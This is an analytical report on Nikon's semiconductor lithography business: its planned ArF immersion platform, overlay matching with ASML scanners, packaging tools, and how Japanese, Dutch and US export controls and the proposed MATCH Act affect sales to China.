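Nikon is also developing a new immersion platform, a basic design for a series of scanners. It will be more compact than the current one, with a new lens and wafer stage, and Nikon says it will process more wafers and need less maintenance. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML’s dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Nikon planned to deliver a prototype to "a major semiconductor maker" by 2027. Nikon won't name its development partner, but the two intend to keep working on later models after 2030. Working with a customer should help Nikon find problems earlier, as ASML did when chipmakers tested its first immersion machines.

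Nikon aims to launch the platform in "fiscal 2028", which could mean the year to March 2028 or the year to March 2029, because the company labels its fiscal years in two ways. On its *Financial Results and Presentation Materials* web page, fiscal 2027 is the year to March 2027, but in its medium-term plan that same year is fiscal 2026. In *Nikon aims to reclaim market share with ASML-compatible ArF immersion lithography system*, Chiang took the launch date to mean the later year, which is more plausible if the prototype arrives in 2027, because the customer will need time to test it. The date could also slip, since TrendForce's *Nikon Aims to Close the Gap on ASML* (2025) cited a Japanese newspaper report that put even the prototype in fiscal 2028.

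Nikon is counting on a growing market for immersion scanners. In 2025, it expected demand to rise by 40–50% over ten years as chipmakers stack more of a chip's parts vertically. It estimated current worldwide sales at slightly under 100 scanners a year, but ASML alone shipped more than that in 2025.

### Matching layers printed by ASML

Most immersion scanners in use come from ASML, so most potential customers would have to run Nikon's machines alongside ASML's. Nikon has therefore promised that its new platform will be compatible with ASML's scanners. Van Gerven (2026), in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*, singled out aligning to layers printed by an ASML machine as a particularly hard problem.

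When the same scanner prints two layers, many of its lens and stage errors repeat and cancel out. Two scanners of the same model have similar errors. Scanners from different makers have different lenses and stages, so their errors can differ more.

Suppose that, at one corner of a field, an ASML scanner prints 1 nm too far to the left and a Nikon scanner prints 1 nm too far to the right. The two layers would be 2 nm apart there, which is nearly all of the 2.1 nm that Nikon allows between two S636E machines. Nikon can adjust its lens and stage motion to match the ASML scanner's errors, but only within a limited range. The errors also change as the lenses warm up, and Nikon's sensors have to read alignment marks that the factory may have designed for ASML's sensors.

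Nikon's standalone alignment station, the Litho Booster, could help by measuring the pattern that an ASML machine left on a wafer before a Nikon machine prints the next layer. Nikon designed the latest version to work with other makers' scanners too (Nikon, 2025), so it could also sell the device to factories that have no Nikon scanners. But better measurement only helps with errors that the scanner can correct.

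Masks are another obstacle, but according to TrendForce, the new platform will accept those made for ASML scanners. A factory could then try a Nikon machine on an existing product without buying new masks. It would still have to check that each layer comes out the same, because the two scanners' lenses may print slightly different line widths from the same mask.

### Will lower prices win orders?

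Ohmura also intends to undercut ASML on price. He says Nikon can afford to because it makes many parts itself. He also says chipmakers would rather have two suppliers than one because that keeps equipment costs down.

Customers have good reason to want a second supplier. ASML ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, and demand for AI chips is straining the supply of equipment. A chipmaker that can't get an ASML scanner soon enough might accept a slightly worse one from Nikon. But chipmakers could also use Nikon's offer to negotiate a discount from ASML and then buy nothing from Nikon.

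The cost advantage is less convincing. Ohmura's own plan gives "insufficient competitiveness in production costs and delivery speed" as one reason for the company's poor results. That criticism covers all of Nikon, so lithography may be an exception. But ASML can spread the cost of developing an immersion scanner over more than a hundred sales a year, while Nikon sells only a handful.

Even a large discount might not persuade a chipmaker to buy a Nikon scanner, because throughput, reliability and overlay also affect its costs. Suppose Nikon charged $20 million less than ASML for an equally fast scanner, and a factory used it for two million wafer exposures a year. Over five years, the discount would save $2 per exposure. If a finished wafer were worth $4,000, the factory would lose that saving if Nikon's scanner ruined one more wafer than ASML's in every 2,000 exposures. A chipmaker therefore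 needs strong evidence that the scanner works well in its own process before the price matters much. Nikon's best opportunity may be on less demanding layers, where small overlay errors do less harm.

### Machines for chip packaging

Nikon's other growth product in lithography is for packaging, the stage at which a factory connects finished chips to each other and to the outside world. AI processors often combine several chips in one package, which needs dense wiring between them. Nikon's DSP-100 prints this wiring on large panels, directly from a digital design instead of a mask. Its finest lines are 1 micrometre wide, about 26 times the resolution limit of an immersion scanner. By May 2026, the machine had received its first order.

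A faster model, the DSP-110, is due in April 2027. According to Nikon, it will process 72 panels an hour, about 40% more than the DSP-100, but its finest lines will be 1.5 micrometres wide. In October 2026, Nikon began developing a machine for 0.5-micrometre lines with a subsidy from NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds industrial research, according to the company's announcement, *Selected for NEDO’s "Research and Development Project*.

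Packaging lets Nikon sell to chipmakers without matching ASML's scanners, but it has strong competitors there too. FACTA's *凋落「ニコン」が縮小均衡路線* (2026), a critical article in a Japanese business magazine, argues that Nikon is behind Canon in advanced packaging and faces a highly successful specialist, ORC Manufacturing, in machines that print without masks. Nikon itself doesn't expect its packaging machines to gain market share before late 2028, when the second half of its five-year plan begins.

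## What may Nikon sell to China, and who buys it?

Nikon can sell most of its lithography range to China without a special licence, but since July 2023 Japanese law has required one for the immersion scanners at the centre of its recovery plan. Nikon sold only dry machines in the year to March 2026, so the rule didn't apply to any of them.

### Japan's 2023 controls

Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, companies need the trade ministry's permission to export anything on a list of sensitive goods defined by technical specification. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2023) added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the list on 23 May 2023, effective 23 July. Eleven are for depositing films, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The remaining four are for lithography. One covers scanners, and the other three cover equipment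 and supplies for EUV.

The rule does not name China, and its controls apply to every destination. The American think tank CSIS stressed this in its translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, because many news reports had described China as the target. The trade minister said the controls were needed because advanced chips could threaten international peace if put to military use, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters on such controls. The minister presented the new items as a supplement to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export control lists. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so Japan and its allies had little chance of agreeing these controls there.

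The licensing procedure depends on the destination. The ministry normally examines each transaction separately. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*, exporters with good internal controls can instead apply for a bulk licence, which covers many transactions at once. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that a simpler procedure would be available for exports to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but that every export to China would need an individual licence. The ministry can still approve sales to China.

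### Which Nikon scanners need a licence?

Under the legal test, a scanner may need a licence if its wavelength, multiplied by a constant and divided by its NA, is 45 nm or less. Japan applies this test in two items with different constants, and only one covers Nikon's immersion scanners.

The older item uses 0.35, which gives 50 nm for a scanner with an NA of 1.35. This test can't cover any water-immersion scanner, because the scanner would need an NA of 1.5 and water allows at most 1.44. The item also covers every scanner with a wavelength below 193 nm, including EUV scanners.

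The 2023 item sets k₁ at 0.25, as the draft text quoted by the Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune shows. This is the lowest value physically possible in a single exposure, so the formula now gives the finest half-pitch the optics could print in theory. At an NA of 1.35, that is just under 36 nm, well below the limit. A dry ArF scanner can't get below 48 nm, because its NA is always less than 1. KrF and i-line machines have even higher minimums.

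The 2023 item originally had no overlay test. From 8 September 2024, the ministry limited it to scanners with a same-machine overlay of 2.4 nm or less, according to its slides, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024). Both conditions were still in force in April 2026, according to CISTEC (2026). The table applies them to Nikon's machines.

| Nikon machine | 0.25 × wavelength / NA | Nikon's overlay rating | Covered by the 2023 item now? |
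|---|---|---|---|
| S635E, S636E | 36 nm | 2.1 nm machine to machine | Yes |
| S625E, S630D, S631E | 36 nm | 1.7 nm same machine | Yes |
| S622D | 36 nm | 2 nm same machine | Yes |
| S621D | 36 nm | 2 nm, measure unspecified | Yes |
| S620D | 36 nm | 3 nm, measure unspecified | Perhaps not |
| S609B | 45.1 nm | 7 nm | No |
| Dry ArF (NA 0.92) | 52 nm | Irrelevant | No |
| KrF | over 62 nm | Irrelevant | No |
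| i-line | over 91 nm | Irrelevant | No |

Nikon gives only a machine-to-machine overlay figure for the S636E, but overlay on a single machine should be at least as good, so it must also be under 2.4 nm. The S620D's status is less certain. If its 3 nm rating refers to one machine, it needed a licence in 2023 but has not needed one under this item since September 2024. That matters mainly for second-hand sales. The S609B, Nikon's first immersion scanner, misses the resolution limit by 0.1 nm.

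Unlisted machines can still need a licence. Japan also has catch-all rules for goods that may be used in weapons work, which apply if the exporter knows of that risk or the ministry warns of it.

### How the Dutch and American limits compare

The United States and the Netherlands also use a constant of 0.25 and a limit of 45 nm, but introduced their overlay limits differently. The first Dutch controls, in September 2023, covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, which left out ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023, the United States claimed control over scanners between 1.5 and 2.4 nm as well, but only those bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Dutch government extended its own licensing to the 1970i and 1980i on 7 September 2024, one day before Japan's amendment took effect.

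Japan's rule was broader than the Dutch one for its first year. Nikon's S625E needed a Japanese licence for export to China from its launch in February 2024, while its closest ASML competitors did not yet need a Dutch one. The ministry gave a level playing field between countries as one reason for the 2024 changes. But Nikon gained little from them, because all of its current immersion scanners are accurate enough to stay on the list.

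Licensing decisions matter as much as thresholds. The Netherlands lets certain Chinese companies buy machines such as the NXT:1980i for older types of chips, as Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a US House committee. If Japan refused to license comparable Nikon machines, those orders would go to ASML.

### Upgrades and measuring equipment

Japan's next round of controls, in force since 28 May 2025, reached other parts of Nikon's business. The ministry's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) added equipment for upgrading immersion scanners. The two tests are whether the equipment brings a scanner within both the 45 nm and the 2.4 nm limits, and whether it raises a listed scanner's output by 1% or more. Under the 2025 wording, equipment needed a licence only if it met both tests, but the text that CISTEC gave in April 2026 requires only one. The 1% threshold is low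 compared with the 8% increase in output from the throughput option that Nikon offered for the S631E.

The 2025 amendment also lists standalone machines that measure a wafer before exposure to improve the overlay or focus of an EUV scanner or of an immersion scanner with an NA above 1.3. That description closely fits Nikon's Litho Booster, so Nikon would probably now need a licence to sell it in China. The amendment also adds software for designing chips that use repeated patterning and software for designing DUV masks, both of which help a factory make finer chips with the scanners it already has.

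### Who are Nikon's Chinese customers?

Nikon does not report unit sales by destination, and its revenue by region includes cameras, so neither figure shows how many scanners went to China. In *Can China build its own ASML?*, Cheng, Li and Tabeta (2025) quoted a supply-chain executive who said that most Chinese production lines still used machines from ASML or Nikon. They did not name a chipmaker that buys from Nikon, and a line can still be using a scanner bought fifteen years ago.

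Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported a count of 343 immersion scanners in China, including 270 from ASML that could make 7 nm chips. The other 73 would include ASML's less capable models as well as any from Nikon, so Nikon's share is at most about a fifth and probably much smaller.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a US congressional investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese chipmakers were aggressively buying advanced DUV scanners like these, which the rules barred only for particular Chinese companies. But the committee studied larger toolmakers such as ASML, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to Nikon.

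Chinese buyers may have rushed to Nikon before the rule took effect. The timing fits, since Nikon's immersion sales rose to 11 scanners in the year to March 2024 and then collapsed. The ministry published its draft on 31 March 2023, one day before Nikon's fiscal year began, which gave customers just over 16 weeks to import a scanner without a licence. But the rule applies according to the date of export, not the date of the order, and scanners take many months to build. Nikon could therefore have met a rush only with machines it had already started building or could divert from other buyers.

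Intel's planned expansion and later spending cuts explain the rise and fall at least as well. No public data show that any of the 11 scanners went to China. Nikon blamed part of its profit shortfall on lost orders from its core American customer, which suggests that losing Intel's orders hurt it more than the controls did.

China may be a more important market for Nikon's simpler machines. Factories that make older chips need KrF and i-line machines, new or refurbished, and Japan's 2023 export-control item covers neither type. But Nikon's sales of refurbished machines fell by two-thirds between the year to March 2024 and the year to March 2026. Even if Chinese demand for used Nikon machines has been strong, it did not prevent that decline.

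### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress would replace case-by-case licensing with something much closer to a ban. The Senate version, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (2026), dates from April 2026. The House version covers components as well as chipmaking equipment. According to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese consultancy, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a rewritten text on 22 April.

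The bill would stop all sales of immersion scanners to China, including those that Japan's current export-control item doesn't cover because their overlay is too poor. The Senate version would also cut off servicing, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography. Japan and the Netherlands still allow their companies to service machines in China.

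Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, including those made by Japanese companies. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* If they did not, the United States would use the rule to impose its own, and a company that broke them could face fines, seizure of assets or loss of access to American technology. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon, Canon and ASML as the bill's main targets. Nikon could hardly defy such controls, since its most important chip customer is American.

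In early December 2026, supporters of the MATCH Act were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill before Congress's holiday recess (Yeh, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). It had not passed by 5 December. The Dutch parliament warned the United States in a letter that the act would create a "coercive relationship", and the Dutch prime minister planned to raise it with President Trump at that month's G20 summit (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *荷蘭致函美國 力保ASML對中國出口光刻機*).

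ASML has far more to lose from the bill than Nikon does. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and Yeh cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. Nikon sells so few immersion scanners anywhere that a sales ban would cost it little. A servicing ban could cost it more, depending on how many of its scanners are in China and whether the ban extended to dry machines. Nikon could also lose sales outside China, because ASML could offer other customers the machines it no longer sold to China, and they would then have less reason to turn to Nikon to avoid a long wait.

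### Would stricter controls work?

Supporters of a wider ban point out that the same immersion scanner can print both the 28 nm chips that the United States is content for China to make and the 7 nm chips it wants to keep China from making. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) therefore treats immersion as the gap in the controls that have kept EUV out of China since 2019. Controls on individual buyers are hard to enforce, because a permitted company can pass a scanner or its output to a forbidden one. A country-wide ban avoids that problem, but it has to cover both suppliers, or Chinese orders will move from one to the other. This is the best argument for including Nikon, even though it sells so little.

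China could go on making 7 nm chips with the 343 scanners it already has, which weakens the case for a ban on sales alone. The dispute over servicing matters because, without spare parts and engineers, those machines would gradually lose accuracy and break down.

@lithos_graphein thinks a servicing ban would be a disaster for the United States. China has roughly 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion by @lithos_graphein's estimate. If ASML stopped servicing them, Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company building China's own immersion scanners, could take over their maintenance and copy them part by part. It would also gain access to the data the machines generate, which would be even more valuable. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the machines' owners can't see it.

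The essay also argues that continued sales keep Chinese competitors out. As evidence, it claims that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon can't get them into advanced factories. Equal quality is doubtful for the finest layers, where Nikon's published overlay is clearly worse, but the essay gives a fair account of how hard it is to displace an established supplier. However, Nikon has to persuade customers who are free to choose. Beijing wants Chinese factories to use only domestic equipment, as Cheng and colleagues reported, and it can push them to accept a worse machine.

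Reverse engineering is a real possibility even under the present rules. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine containing export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. ASML told Reuters that no EUV system had ever gone to a customer in China, according to a copy of the report on the forum SemiWiki. The builders therefore had to find components elsewhere. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it does not show that Nikon sold anything to the project. Parts can also come from second-hand scanners, and new export controls do little to prevent this once the machines are in China.

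Fortune (2024) reported that China had threatened to retaliate if Japan further tightened its controls on chip equipment, and that Toyota was worried. Japan also has to weigh that risk to its whole economy, of which Nikon's scanners are a very small part.

It is harder to say how far the controls have sped up Chinese substitutes. Chinese attempts to build advanced scanners began nearly twenty years ago, but the 2023 rules gave chipmakers a stronger reason to test domestic machines. Aishengna's planned output is too small to endanger ASML, and an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *Inclusive governance takes center stage as open source AI gambit DUV milestone*, called the plan a defensive move to protect supplies for older chips. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, put the first viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm chips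 as late as 2038. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for ArF immersion resist, so Aishengna's customers will need foreign resist even if they no longer need foreign scanners.

Nikon has more reason than ASML to worry about Chinese competition. Its best chance is on less demanding layers, and a 28 nm-class Chinese machine could soon be good enough for those. If Aishengna meets its target of about 20 immersion scanners for 2027, it will build more that year than Nikon has sold in the past three years.
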